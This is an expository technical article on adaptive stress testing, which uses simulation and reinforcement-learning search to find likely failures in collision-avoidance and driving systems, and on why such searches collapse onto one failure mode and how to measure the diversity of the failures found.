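# Adaptive stress testing: from finding one failure to finding many different ones

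## What adaptive stress testing is and how it searches

Adaptive stress testing uses simulation to find ways an autonomous system can fail. An engineer connects the system under test, for example a driving policy or an airliner's collision-avoidance software, to a simulated world. A search algorithm then varies conditions the system does not control, such as wind, sensor noise or a pedestrian's acceleration, until a run ends in a crash. The algorithm favors more likely crashes over less likely ones. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method to study ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was then developing for large aircraft. Other researchers have since applied it to cars and ships.

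The search favors likely runs because almost any system will fail in a hostile enough environment. An oncoming car can always swerve into the wrong lane at the last moment, and no driving policy can prevent that collision. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives this reason for ranking failures by probability. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks: finding any failure (falsification), finding the most likely failure, and estimating how often the system fails. Adaptive stress testing does the second. It treats the system as a black box, so the tester needs to be able to run the system but doesn't need to understand its internal workings.

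### Why random simulation wastes effort

The obvious alternative is direct Monte Carlo sampling, which runs the simulation many times with disturbances drawn at random at their real-world frequencies. This gives an unbiased estimate of how often failures occur, but it is an inefficient way to collect examples of them. Lee and colleagues reproduce FAA figures from almost six million simulated encounters, in which the probability of a near mid-air collision (two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other) was 1.744 × 10⁻⁴ with ACAS X on board. At that rate, random sampling takes about 5,700 encounters on average to find each failure. The figure for the older system, TCAS, is about 4,600, so finding each example takes more simulations as the system gets safer.

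Long runs make failures even harder to find. An encounter of fifty steps, with several disturbances at each, is a point in a space of more than a hundred dimensions, and a collision may require a turn at one moment and a climb ten seconds later. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) lists high dimensionality and rarity among the main obstacles to failure search. Random sampling also makes no use of near misses. A run in which two aircraft pass 600 feet apart has no effect on what the sampler tries next.

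### The search as a decision process

Adaptive stress testing needs a simulator that advances in discrete time steps, with the system under test inside it. At each step $t$ a disturbance $x_t$ perturbs the environment. A model, which engineers build from expert judgement or from data, supplies the probability density $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ of that disturbance in the current state $s_t$. The tester defines a set $E$ of states that count as failures, and a solver chooses the disturbances. The formal problem is to

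$$\text{maximise } \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to } s_T \in E,$$

that is, to find the most probable run that ends in failure at its final step $T$. Since disturbances are usually continuous, $p$ is a density, and the product serves to compare runs with one another rather than to state how often any of them will happen.

Lee and colleagues recast this as a decision problem in 2015, and later papers use a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts repeatedly under uncertainty. It consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state given only the current state and action, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor that sets how much later rewards count. Here the solver is the agent, and its actions are the disturbances. The system under test is part of the agent's environment, along with the road or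 the sky. The discount factor is 1, because any discount would penalize an unlikely disturbance less late in a run than early in it.

The reward has to turn the constraint and the objective into a single number. Lee and colleagues use

$$R(s,x) = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without failure} \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at every other step.} \end{cases}$$

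The payoff $R_E$ is a fixed, non-negative bonus that is the same for slight and severe failures. Once the solver has found a failure, it therefore works only on making the run more probable.

The penalty $d$ is a miss distance, such as the distance between two aircraft at their closest point. In the original 2015 formulation, the payoff was 0 and the penalty was minus infinity. That expresses the problem exactly, but every safe run scores the same, so the search amounts to random sampling until it finds a failure. With a distance term, a pass at 600 feet scores better than a pass at 6,000 feet.

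The reward at each step before the end is the log-probability. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so these rewards add up to the logarithm of the product of probabilities in the formal problem. The failing run with the highest total is therefore the most probable one.

In a simple example, a drone hovers near a wall for three time steps, and at each step a gust pushes it with a strength drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A steady push, (1, 1, 1), drives the drone into the wall, and so does a single late jolt, (0, 0, 2). The density of a sequence is proportional to $e^{-\frac{1}{2}\sum x_t^2}$. The squares sum to 3 for the steady push and 4 for the jolt, so the steady push is $e^{1/2} \approx 1.65$ times as likely. The summed log-densities are −4.26 for the steady push and −4.76 for the jolt.

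Now let $R_E$ be 0, and suppose the drone stays one metre from the wall when there are no gusts. That run scores −2.76 for its gusts and −1 for its distance, a total of −3.76, which is higher than the score of either crash. A solver that maximised this reward would therefore choose no gusts over a crash. To prevent this, the gap between $R_E$ and the penalty must be larger than anything the solver could gain by choosing likelier disturbances. Here, an $R_E$ of 10 would be enough. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, therefore include a large constant in the penalty and treat the distance term as an optional aid.

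Some versions replace the log-probability with a term based on the Mahalanobis distance $M$, which measures how far a disturbance lies from its mean in units of its usual spread, across several variables at once. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) subtracts $\log(1+M)$ at each step as a proxy. For normally distributed disturbances, the log-density falls with $M^2/2$, which penalizes one large disturbance more than several moderate ones, while $\log(1+M)$ penalizes the several moderate ones more. In the drone example, the penalty would be 3 log 2 ≈ 2.08 for the steady push and log 3 ≈ 1.10 for the late jolt, so the solver would return the late jolt, even though it is the less likely crash.

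### Two solvers

Any reinforcement-learning algorithm, meaning one that learns by trial and error to collect reward, can in principle serve as the solver. The early work used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible runs in which each branch is a choice of disturbance. Every iteration starts at the root and walks down, at each node taking the branch with the highest value of

$$Q(s,x) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(s)}{N(s,x)}}.$$

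$Q$ is the average total reward that has followed from that branch, $N$ counts visits, and $c$ sets the weight of a bonus for rarely tried branches. When the walk reaches a state that is not yet in the tree, the algorithm adds it, completes the run with random disturbances, and uses the result to update $Q$ along the path. Because the possible disturbances are practically endless, a rule called progressive widening permits a new branch only while a node has fewer than $kN(s)^\alpha$ of them. With the values in the aircraft studies, $k = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.85$, a node with 100 visits has about 25 branches, and on the remaining visits the search retries existing branches.

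The researchers received ACAS X as a compiled program with a hidden internal state, so they had the solver choose the seed of the simulator's random-number generator instead of the disturbance itself. A given seed always produces the same disturbance from the same state, so the solver can return to any earlier point by restarting the simulator and replaying the seeds. However, neighbouring seeds produce unrelated disturbances, so the solver cannot slightly adjust a promising one. NASA's *AdaStress*, a software package for adaptive stress testing, also supports "gray-box" simulators, which expose their random variables so that the solver can sample them directly.

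Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network instead of a tree. In Koren and colleagues' version, the network takes the state of the simulation and outputs the mean of a normal distribution, from which the solver draws the next disturbance. After each batch of simulated experience, the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make disturbances that led to more reward than expected more likely. The algorithm they used, trust region policy optimisation, limits how much one update can change the network's behaviour. The network can apply what it has learned in one state to similar states, whereas the tree holds information only about the sequences it contains.

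### Near mid-air collisions

In the ACAS X experiments, the disturbances were the pilots' own changes of speed, climb rate and turn rate. The probabilities of these changes came from a statistical model that MIT Lincoln Laboratory fitted to radar data from across US airspace. The simulated sensors had no noise, and the pilots obeyed every advisory, responding five seconds after the first and three seconds after any later one.

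Lee and colleagues ran 2,000 iterations of tree search from each of 100 starting positions for two aircraft and found a near mid-air collision in 18 of them. With three aircraft converging on a point and 1,000 iterations per encounter, they found near mid-air collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. The remaining encounters are inconclusive because the search may have stopped too early or no near mid-air collision may be reachable from that start. Lee and colleagues also compared tree search with random sampling (direct Monte Carlo) on 100 two-aircraft encounters, giving both methods the same computing time on a laptop. Tree search found more near mid-air collisions as the time limit increased, while random sampling found none at any limit they tried.

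The researchers then sorted the collisions by hand. In several, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded, so the pilot began the instructed climb from below the other aircraft. Others involved hard turns, or a sudden vertical acceleration towards an aircraft that was about to pass. The three-aircraft search found a deadlock. The software coordinates climbs and descents between pairs of aircraft, so with three aircraft, each one can receive conflicting messages from the other two. All three then get the same target climb rate and never separate vertically. The ACAS X developers already knew of this problem and were working on it, so finding it was a useful check on the method.

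Each search returned only its best run, so some of this variety must come from the different starting positions. The later article adds a variant that compares two systems, and its results contributed to the certification case for ACAS X, which the US aviation standards body RTCA accepted in September 2018.

### A car at a crosswalk

In 2018, Koren and colleagues presented a study that extended the method to road vehicles. A car with a desired speed of 25 miles per hour approaches a crosswalk. Its driving policy is a modified version of the Intelligent Driver Model, a simple rule for following traffic. The modified version treats the nearest pedestrian in the road as the vehicle ahead. At each step, the solver sets six numbers for each pedestrian: two components of acceleration and four errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity.

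The experiments used three set-ups. In the first two, one pedestrian starts either 2 or 4 metres short of the centre of the near lane. In the third, two pedestrians approach from opposite sides. Because the proxy measures likelihood, a reward closer to zero means a more likely collision.

| Set-up | Tree search: simulator steps | Tree search: reward | Same, sensor noise set to zero | Deep learning: simulator steps | Deep learning: reward |
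|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m | 4.91 × 10⁸ | −131 | −71 | 8 × 10⁵ | −62 |
| One pedestrian, 4 m | 1.85 × 10⁶ | −38 | −15 | 8 × 10⁵ | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 1.61 × 10⁹ | −161 | −104 | 1 × 10⁶ | −52 |

Deep reinforcement learning found a better-scoring collision than tree search every time. Much of the difference in score comes from small sensor errors that tree search never reduced to zero. The proxy may penalize these errors too heavily, because $\log(1+M)$ is steepest at zero, where the true penalty is flat.

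Koren and colleagues write that deep learning needed less than 1 per cent of the simulator steps that tree search did, but their numbers give 43 per cent in the 4-metre set-up. They also multiplied the average tree-search count by 100 to account for the repeated runs needed to be confident in the result. A single tree search in that set-up reached a collision after about 18,500 steps, far fewer than the 800,000 for deep learning. In the two harder set-ups, deep learning needed fewer steps even without the multiplication, by factors of about 6 and 16.

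Only the 4-metre collision pointed to a fault in the car. The modified model does not respond to anyone who has not yet stepped into the road, so it reacts too late to a pedestrian who keeps walking. In the other two set-ups, the researchers blamed the pedestrian, so those collisions gave the car's designer nothing to fix.

### Ships in 2026

In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) used the method to test a ship's collision-avoidance system against two other ships controlled by the solver. The solver places up to five intermediate waypoints for each ship instead of steering at every moment, and each change of direction is limited to 30 degrees. The solver receives only part of the simulation's state, so the researchers gave one version a memory of past observations by using recurrent proximal policy optimisation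 (PPO). They compared it with ordinary PPO and with soft actor-critic, another learning algorithm.

The researchers trained each solver five times, for 10 million steps each time, and tested it on the 100 traffic situations used in training. The ship under test collided in an average of 66.8 per cent of runs with the recurrent solver, 65.2 per cent with ordinary PPO and 51.8 per cent with soft actor-critic. Ordinary PPO's five results ranged from 58 to 71 per cent, so the recurrent solver's 1.6-point lead is weak evidence that memory helps. Changing the system under test had a much larger effect. When the researchers made the ship evade to port instead of starboard, the collision rate of a trained recurrent solver fell from 68 to 19 per cent. After another 10 million steps of training on both versions, the rate reached 55 per cent.

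As in the older design, the reward is 0 for a failure, and a run that ends safely gets a penalty that grows with the logarithm of the final distance. Before the run ends, the reward penalises abrupt changes of direction and favours courses that intercept the ship under test, but it contains no model of how real ships sail. The resulting collisions look plausible but are not necessarily the most likely ones.

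### Failure modes

A collision rate also leaves open in how many different ways the ships collided. In reliability engineering a failure mode is a description of how a fault shows itself, and Sitorus and colleagues use the term in that sense. Research on failure search also has a statistical sense, which starts from the failure distribution: the probability distribution of disturbances, given that the run ends in failure,

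$$p(x \mid \text{failure}) = \begin{cases} p(x)/P_{\text{fail}} & \text{if } x \text{ leads to failure} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $x$ is now a whole sequence of disturbances and $P_{\text{fail}}$ is the overall probability of failure. Lipkis and Agogino, in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, work with the modes of this distribution, which are its separate peaks. A failure mode in this sense is a group of similar failures, separated from other groups by runs that do not fail or are much less likely. A system with several such groups is multimodal, a word that elsewhere often refers to several kinds of sensor or data.

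Suppose that every blend of the drone's two crashes, such as the gusts (0.5, 0.5, 1.5), leaves it clear of the wall. The steady push and the late jolt then belong to different failure modes, and an engineer would want to know about both. But the steady push is the better solution to the formal problem, which gives no credit for also finding the jolt. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) describes the search's tendency to converge to a single failure as the main disadvantage of treating validation as optimisation.

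## Why the search keeps returning the same failure

The crashes that an adaptive stress test returns are often versions of the same crash. This repetition results from the problem the search is solving, so a better solver or more computing time would not prevent it.

### Repetition follows from the objective

The reward makes the solver seek the failing run with the highest density $p(x)$. The failure distribution divides $p(x)$ by the same number, $P_{\text{fail}}$, for every failing run, so that run is also its peak:

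$$\arg\max_{x \text{ fails}} \; p(x) = \arg\max_x \; p(x \mid \text{failure}).$$

The basic method therefore searches for a single point, the one with the highest reward. The reward for a run depends only on that run, so a crash the solver has already found a thousand times scores as high as it did the first time.

Returning the $k$ best runs instead of one, as some implementations do, does not help much. Lipkis and Agogino argued in 2023 that with enough training the top $k$ will all be minor variations of the optimum. Disturbances are usually continuous, so slightly changing those in the best crash normally gives another crash that is almost as likely. There are infinitely many of these near-copies, and the closest ones fill the list because they are all more likely than the best crash in any other failure mode. Any variety in the list depends on how widely the algorithm explored before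 it converged and how many inferior solutions it stored. A search that stops early can therefore return a more varied list than one that runs to the end.

### A disturbance with two ways to fail

Suppose a run has one step and one disturbance $X$, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The system fails if $X$ is above 3 or below −3.2. The density is 0.00443 at 3 and 0.00238 at −3.2, so the first is about 1.86 times as high, and a perfect maximiser returns 3 every time. The two sides are closer in importance than that suggests:

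$$P(X > 3) = 0.001350, \qquad P(X < -3.2) = 0.000687, \qquad P_{\text{fail}} = 0.002037.$$

The left side accounts for about 34 per cent of the failure probability, so roughly 337 of 1,000 failures collected at their natural frequencies would be there. The maximiser would return none of them. Every disturbance between 3 and 3.2 is more likely than −3.2, so a fully converged list of the ten thousand most likely failures would lie entirely in that interval.

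The failure mode the search misses can even be the more probable one. If a backup controller took over whenever the disturbance exceeded 3.1, the right side would shrink to the interval from 3 to 3.1, with a probability of 0.000382. The left side would then hold 64 per cent of the failure probability, but the maximiser would still return 3 because it compares only the heights of the peaks, not how much probability lies around them.

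A real solver can also get stuck on the lower peak. If its early random disturbances happen to cause crashes on the left, it may go on refining those and settle at −3.2. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse how a small early lead grows. They consider a learner that chooses among several outcomes, produces outcome $i$ with probability $p_i$ and improves its average reward by gradient ascent. The ratio between two outcomes then changes according to

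$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j,$$

where the advantage $a_i$ is the reward for outcome $i$ minus the learner's current average reward. Take two equally good crashes worth 1 each, and safe runs worth 0. If the solver currently crashes on the left in 20 per cent of runs and on the right in 10 per cent, its average reward is 0.3 and both crashes have an advantage of 0.7. The left crash gets an update of 0.14 and the right crash 0.07, so the left pulls further ahead although it is no better. The advantage shrinks as safe runs become rare, which slows the process down but does not reverse it.

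Sinha and colleagues conclude that maximising expected reward causes collapse even with perfect exploration. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026), which studies language models trained on automatically checked answers, explains the cause more carefully. A pass/fail reward gives every correct solution the same score, so the concentration must come from the optimiser's updates. In adaptive stress testing, the optimiser and the reward both contribute. The optimiser amplifies early leads, and the reward ranks 3 above −3.2, so changing only the optimiser would leave that ranking in place. Sinha and colleagues tested grid, language and molecule-design tasks, so their results support the general mechanism but do not show how strong it is in a driving or flight simulator.

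### When the search finds no failure

A search can also fail to find any crash, which is a separate problem with a different cause. More training gives the solver more chances to find a first failure, but it also makes the failures it returns more alike.

Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, trace this second fault to the reward for likely disturbances. A mature system fails only after a series of unlikely events, so a reward for likely ones can lead the solver away from every failure. In the two-sided example, the log-density is −0.92 at 0 and −5.12 at 2.9. If all safe runs receive the same final penalty, each small step from 0 towards 3 lowers the reward until the disturbance passes 3 and causes a crash. A solver that adjusts its disturbances gradually will return to 0, where no crash occurs. The distance term normally corrects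 this, but for some systems nobody knows how to measure how close a run came to failure.

Go-Explore is an algorithm for such problems. It had set records on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which a player must complete several tasks before scoring. Koren and Kochenderfer adapted its first phase to failure search as follows:

1. The algorithm keeps a pool of cells. Each cell stands for one time step combined with one coarse range of disturbances, and stores the best sequence found so far that leads there.
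2. It picks a cell at random, favouring cells with a high estimated value and cells that earlier runs have seldom visited or started from.
3. It replays the stored sequence to return to that cell, then continues with random disturbances.
4. It adds any new cells it reaches to the pool, and replaces a stored sequence when it finds a better-scoring or shorter one.

The algorithm can return to a promising point, so it doesn't have to rediscover a long sequence of unlikely disturbances by chance. The second phase, the backward algorithm, takes the best crash from the first phase and trains a neural network to improve on it. Training begins at the last step before the crash, and the starting point moves back one step at a time until the network controls the whole run.

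The experiment used the crosswalk and the modified Intelligent Driver Model from the 2018 study. Each solver had 100 iterations with a batch size of 500.

| Set-up | Pedestrian's distance | Steps | Distance term | Deep learning | Tree search | Go-Explore, first phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 m | 50 | Yes | Likeliest crash | Crash | Worst result |
| Medium | 6 m | 50 | No | None | Likelier crash | Crash |
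| Hard | 6 m | 100 | No | None | None | Crash |

The hard set-up differs from the medium one only in having twice as many time steps, each half as long, so the longer sequence explains why tree search stopped finding crashes. Deep learning's failure in the medium set-up is harder to interpret, because the researchers removed the distance term and moved the pedestrian 2 metres back at the same time, and they gave the network no bonus for varying its disturbances. The backward algorithm improved every crash any solver had found, though its batches were ten times as large.

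Go-Explore addresses only the exploration problem. Its pool spreads the search over many sequences, but Koren and Kochenderfer still judged each solver by the likelihood of its best crash. The backward algorithm then searches for more likely crashes near the one it started from, so the result tends to stay in the same failure mode.

### Restarting from many positions

The most common way to get variety from the basic method is to run it many times from different initial conditions. This works when the most likely failure depends on where the run starts. Suppose the system in the two-sided example starts at position $\delta$ and fails if $\delta + X$ is above 3 or below −3.2. The right-hand crash needs a disturbance of size $3 - \delta$ and the left-hand crash needs one of size $3.2 + \delta$, so the left-hand crash is more likely when $\delta$ is below −0.1. A tester who draws starting positions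 from −0.5 to 0.5 will see both crashes, but will see only the right-hand one if the range is 0 to 0.5.

The aircraft studies show that few restarts may find a failure. Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 starting positions for encounters in which ACAS X allowed a near mid-air collision and the older TCAS did not. They kept the ten best runs from each position. Of these 27,000 runs, 28 contained a near mid-air collision, and they came from 10 starting positions. When the researchers reversed the roles of the two systems, they found 39 near mid-air collisions from 22 positions. They did not measure how similar the failures from one position were, but the top-$k$ argument gives a reason to expect near-copies. The number of starting positions that led to failures is therefore a safer guide to variety than the number of failures.

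Lipkis and Agogino describe restarting as essentially a Monte Carlo search over starting positions. The solver can't reuse a tree built from one position at another, so each search starts from scratch, even when the two positions are almost the same. The number of searches also grows quickly with the number of starting variables. The crosswalk has five: the pedestrian's two coordinates, the car's position and the two speeds. A grid with two ranges per variable needs $2^5 = 32$ searches, one with three needs 243, and one with ten would need 100,000.

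### One policy for all starting positions

*Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2019) replaced the separate searches with a single recurrent neural network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps in the run. At each step, the network takes the starting conditions and the previous disturbance as input and outputs a probability distribution over the next disturbance. Every training run starts from a random point in the five-dimensional space, so what the network learns from one start can improve its behaviour at similar ones.

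The researchers divided the space into 32 bins and compared this general network with solvers run separately at the centre of each bin. As in the 2018 study, a reward closer to zero means a more likely crash.

| Solver | Crashes, out of 32 | Best reward |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search at each centre | 21 | −145.8 |
| Feed-forward network for each centre | 29 | −139.4 |
| Recurrent network for each centre | 30 | −125.5 |
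| General network, tested at the centres | 25 | −98.9 |
| General network, best start in each bin | 32 | −91.7 |

The most likely crash was not at any of the 32 centres, so a grid would have missed it. The general network converged after about 100 iterations, while the separate recurrent networks were still improving after 500. The 32 out of 32 result is less impressive because in that test the network could try many starting positions in each bin and keep the best result. When tested only at the centres, it found fewer crashes than either set of specialised networks. The study also did not compare the crashes with one another, so the crashes in all 32 bins could be of the same kind.

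Lipkis and Agogino argue theoretically that a policy of this sort can represent different failure modes. Let $\mathcal{S}_0$ be the set of possible starting states and $\mathcal{F}_k$ the region of failure states belonging to mode $k$. Their proposition is that, with sufficient training, the optimal policy is "weakly guaranteed" to capture every mode for which $\mathcal{F}_k \cap \mathcal{S}_0$ is not empty. In their proof, if $\mathcal{F}_k$ overlaps $\mathcal{S}_0$, then mode $k$ is the most likely failure from some starting states. Unlimited random sampling will eventually include those states. Because the optimal policy produces the most likely failure from every state, it must produce mode $k$ from those.

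The proof assumes unlimited training, a learning algorithm that reaches the optimum and a network large enough to represent it. Lipkis and Agogino acknowledge that these conditions make the argument largely theoretical. The condition on starting states is also odd in practice, because a run that starts inside a failure region has already failed. In their test, an aircraft landing in gusts can miss the runway on either side. No run starts in a failure state, yet the trained policy found both failures. The argument needs only the weaker condition that each mode is the most likely failure from some set of starting states that training will sample.

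Lipkis and Agogino note that each starting state leads to only one failure region. If two failures are possible from the same state, the policy captures only the more likely one. In the two-sided example, a perfectly trained policy that starts at 0 returns 3, as the basic search does. The left-hand crash appears only if the tester includes starts below −0.1, and a tester who doesn't know about that crash has no particular reason to include them.

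### Signs of mode collapse

The failure rate is a poor warning sign of mode collapse, because a search that keeps finding the same failure can still have a very high rate. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planner of a commercial self-driving truck by adding errors to the estimated position of a car cutting into the truck's lane. Random simulation found no collisions in 2,000 runs. Adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6 per cent of 300 runs, against 3.1 per cent for a diffusion model trained to sample from the failure distribution. Each collision cost about 2 cents of computing with adaptive stress testing and 52 cents with the diffusion model. But Warner and colleagues report that adaptive stress testing was susceptible to mode collapse and that its failures all followed a similar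 pattern, while the diffusion model found more varied ones.

A tester can also compare the likelihoods of failures found by different methods, or by runs with different random seeds. If a second search finds a likelier crash of another kind, the first has stopped at a local peak. The failures from adaptive stress testing had an average log-probability of about −2,870, compared with −1,491 for those from the diffusion model, so adaptive stress testing had found much less likely failures even though it searches for the likeliest one.

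The disturbances themselves give more direct evidence. Warner and colleagues analysed 300 failures from adaptive stress testing with principal component analysis, which finds the patterns that account for most of the variation in a set of data. If a few patterns account for nearly all of it, the failures are close copies of one another. The sideways errors were very consistent, but the errors along the road varied more, and their first three patterns accounted for only 40 per cent of the variation. The researchers then sorted the failures into three clusters using K-means, an algorithm that returns as many clusters as the user requests. The three clusters therefore don't prove that there are three failure modes. To show that, a tester would also need to check the runs that fall between the clusters.

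The averaged patterns also showed that the solver added an unnecessary error to the right before the error to the left that the collision required. When a whole set of failures shares a detail that the crash does not need, the detail probably comes from the solver, not from a weakness in the truck.

Varied disturbances can also hide repetition in the outcomes. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) compares three generators of driving tests and counts the distinct kinds of collision in each run. ChatScene, which is based on a language model, proposed scenarios almost as novel as those from the best method (0.522 against 0.539 on the same scale), but it produced about 199 kinds of collision, compared with 405 for the best method. Differently worded scenarios often led to similar behaviour on the road. The reward would not have exposed this repetition either, because scenarios that reveal different weaknesses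 can have the same score, as *SPHINX* (2026) points out.

Sometimes the failures are alike because the system has one dominant weakness. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026), a search against one driving planner mostly produced scenes with cars cutting in, while the same search against another planner produced a wider variety of scenes. Running the search on a second system therefore helps check whether the solver can find varied failures at all, but it cannot rule out that the solver missed other failures in the first system.

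## Choosing a measure of diversity

To measure how varied a set of failures is, a tester has to decide what to compare about each pair of failures and how to combine the comparisons into one number. The same two crashes can be very different under one description and identical under another, and two formulas for combining the comparisons can rank the same two searches in opposite orders.

### What to compare

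Testers compare failures by their scenario parameters, their disturbances, their whole trajectories, a few features at the most critical moment, or the type of outcome.

Scenario parameters are the numbers that fix a run in advance, such as starting positions and speeds. Javanmardi, Rajesh and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Safety-Critical Scenario Generation for Automated Vehicles*, use three of them to describe two cars meeting at an intersection: the time at which each car enters and the speed of the other car. Their distance between two runs with parameters $\eta$ and $\eta'$ is

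$$d_p = \sqrt{\frac{1}{r}\sum_{m=1}^{r} (\eta_m - \eta'_m)^2},$$

where $r$ is the number of parameters. A tester can compute this before running any simulation, but it can separate runs that are really the same. Both cars in the model keep a constant speed on a fixed path, so if both enter three seconds later, the same collision simply happens three seconds later. The formula puts these two runs $\sqrt{6} \approx 2.4$ apart. It also adds squared seconds to squared metres per second, so the speed, which has the widest range, counts most unless the tester rescales it.

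Parameters can also leave out something important. If a tester describes a cut-in by its starting time, duration and speed, one in which the driver hesitates halfway has the same parameters as one in which the driver doesn't. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) proposes checking such simplifying assumptions by simulating the scenario with and without them and comparing the outcomes.

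Disturbances are the natural choice for a tester who wants the probability of each failure mode, because the failure distribution is defined over them. But the ordinary distance between two sequences of disturbances can be misleading, because it compares them step by step. In the drone example, the late jolt (0, 0, 2) is 1.73 away from the steady push (1, 1, 1), but 2.83 away from (0, 2, 0), the same jolt one step earlier.

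Long runs add a second problem. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* includes an aircraft test with 1,200 disturbances per run, one error in each of six measurements at each of 200 steps. Suppose that 1,200 disturbances are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1, and that a crash needs a slight, steady push to one side that shifts their sum by three of the sum's standard deviations. Two crashes with pushes to the same side have an average squared distance of 2 × 1,200 = 2,400. For pushes to opposite sides, the average is 2,400 + 36. Taking square roots gives distances of about 49.0 and 49.4, so random noise almost hides the difference between the two failure modes.

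Whole trajectories include where the vehicles went and how the system under test reacted, so comparing them can separate a crash in which the car braked late from one in which it never braked. But two runs may share a long, uneventful approach that reduces the average distance between them, and runs of different lengths need to be aligned. Some searches add a distance between trajectories to the reward to push the solver away from crashes it has already found.

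Javanmardi and colleagues avoid the uneventful parts by comparing runs only at the moment when the two vehicles are closest. They measure two angles. The first, $\theta$, is the difference between the vehicles' headings, which separates a head-on collision from a rear-end one. The second, $\varphi$, is the direction of the other vehicle from the tested car, which separates an impact on the front from one on the side. The distance is

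$$d_f = \sqrt{w_1\,\Delta\theta^2 + w_2\,\Delta\varphi^2},$$

with weights that the tester chooses. On a highway, where most vehicles point the same way, Javanmardi and colleagues suggest a smaller weight for the heading. In their experiments, a search that kept failures apart by parameters still returned several crashes with similar angles.

Angle differences must account for wraparound, because 179° and −179° are only 2° apart. The correction that Javanmardi and colleagues give works only when the larger angle comes first, and returns 358° for this pair in the other order. Taking the absolute value of the difference before applying the correction fixes this. The angles also contain no information about what led to the crash, which is a more basic limitation. A car that failed to detect the other vehicle and a car that misjudged its speed can hit it at exactly the same angles.

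The type of outcome is the coarsest level. A tester labels each crash, for example as head-on, side-on or rear-end, and counts two crashes as different only if their labels differ. Engineers can read the result easily, but it depends on how finely the labels divide the crashes. *Teach-to-Crash* reports hundreds of kinds of collision per run, which a scheme with only three labels could not show. Every level leaves something out, so scoring diversity at two levels is more informative than scoring it at one. For example, scoring both disturbances and outcomes can show that failures vary widely in their disturbances but all end in the same kind of impact.

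### Counting types of failure

A distance compares two failures, while a diversity score describes a whole set. The simplest score is the number of types, $S$, that appear in the set. It treats a type that appears once the same as a type that appears a thousand times, so testers may also want to know how evenly the failures are divided. If $p_i$ is the share of failures that belong to type $i$, the effective number of types is

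$$D = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{S} p_i \log p_i\Big),$$

and $D/S$ measures evenness. With 100 failures divided equally among four types, $D$ is 4. With 97 failures of one type and one each of three others, $S$ is still 4, but $D$ is only 1.18.

A low $D$ isn't always a fault. If one type really accounts for 97 per cent of failures, a sampler that reproduces the failure distribution should return a set like the second one. A tester can raise $D$ from 1.18 to 4 without finding anything new, by throwing away 96 of the 97 common failures. For a tester who only wants to know which types exist, $S$ is more useful.

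The Vendi Score extends $D$ to failures without labels. It takes a table of similarities between every pair of failures, where 1 means identical, divides it by the number of failures, and uses the eigenvalues of the result in place of the shares $p_i$. If failures of the same type have similarity 1 and all others have similarity 0, the score equals $D$. With partial similarities, the score can fall when failures become less similar. *Measuring Diversity* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) gives an example with three points on a circle in which moving one point away from both of the others lowers the score from 1.941 to 1.916.

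### Average distance and spread

The mean pairwise distance is the average over all pairs in a set of $M$ failures:

$$Q = \frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} d(x_i, x_j).$$

Javanmardi and colleagues use this measure with their two angles. It needs no labels or grid, but it gives the highest scores to failures at opposite extremes, even when many of them are copies.

Suppose a tester records where each impact lands along the side of a car, from 0 at the front to 10 at the rear. One search returns set A, {0, 0, 10, 10}, and another returns set B, {0, 3, 6, 9}. In A, four of the six pairs are 10 apart and the other two are pairs of identical impacts, so the mean distance between pairs is 40/6 ≈ 6.67. In B, the six distances add up to 30, so the mean is 5.0. A scores higher although it contains only two different impacts.

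If the first search finds a new impact at 5, its mean distance falls from 6.67 to 6.0, so a tester relying on this score would conclude that the discovery made the set less diverse. Mironov and Prokhorenkova show the same effect in two dimensions. For 16 points in a unit square, the highest possible mean distance is 0.91, which is reached by putting four points in each corner. A configuration that spreads the points over the square reaches only 0.71.

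Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, use results from a cheap system, such as a simulator, to choose tests for an expensive one. They describe their coverage score as an average pairwise distance, but the formula they print is

$$C_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i,j \in \{1,\dots,k\}} \lVert x^i - x^j \rVert^2.$$

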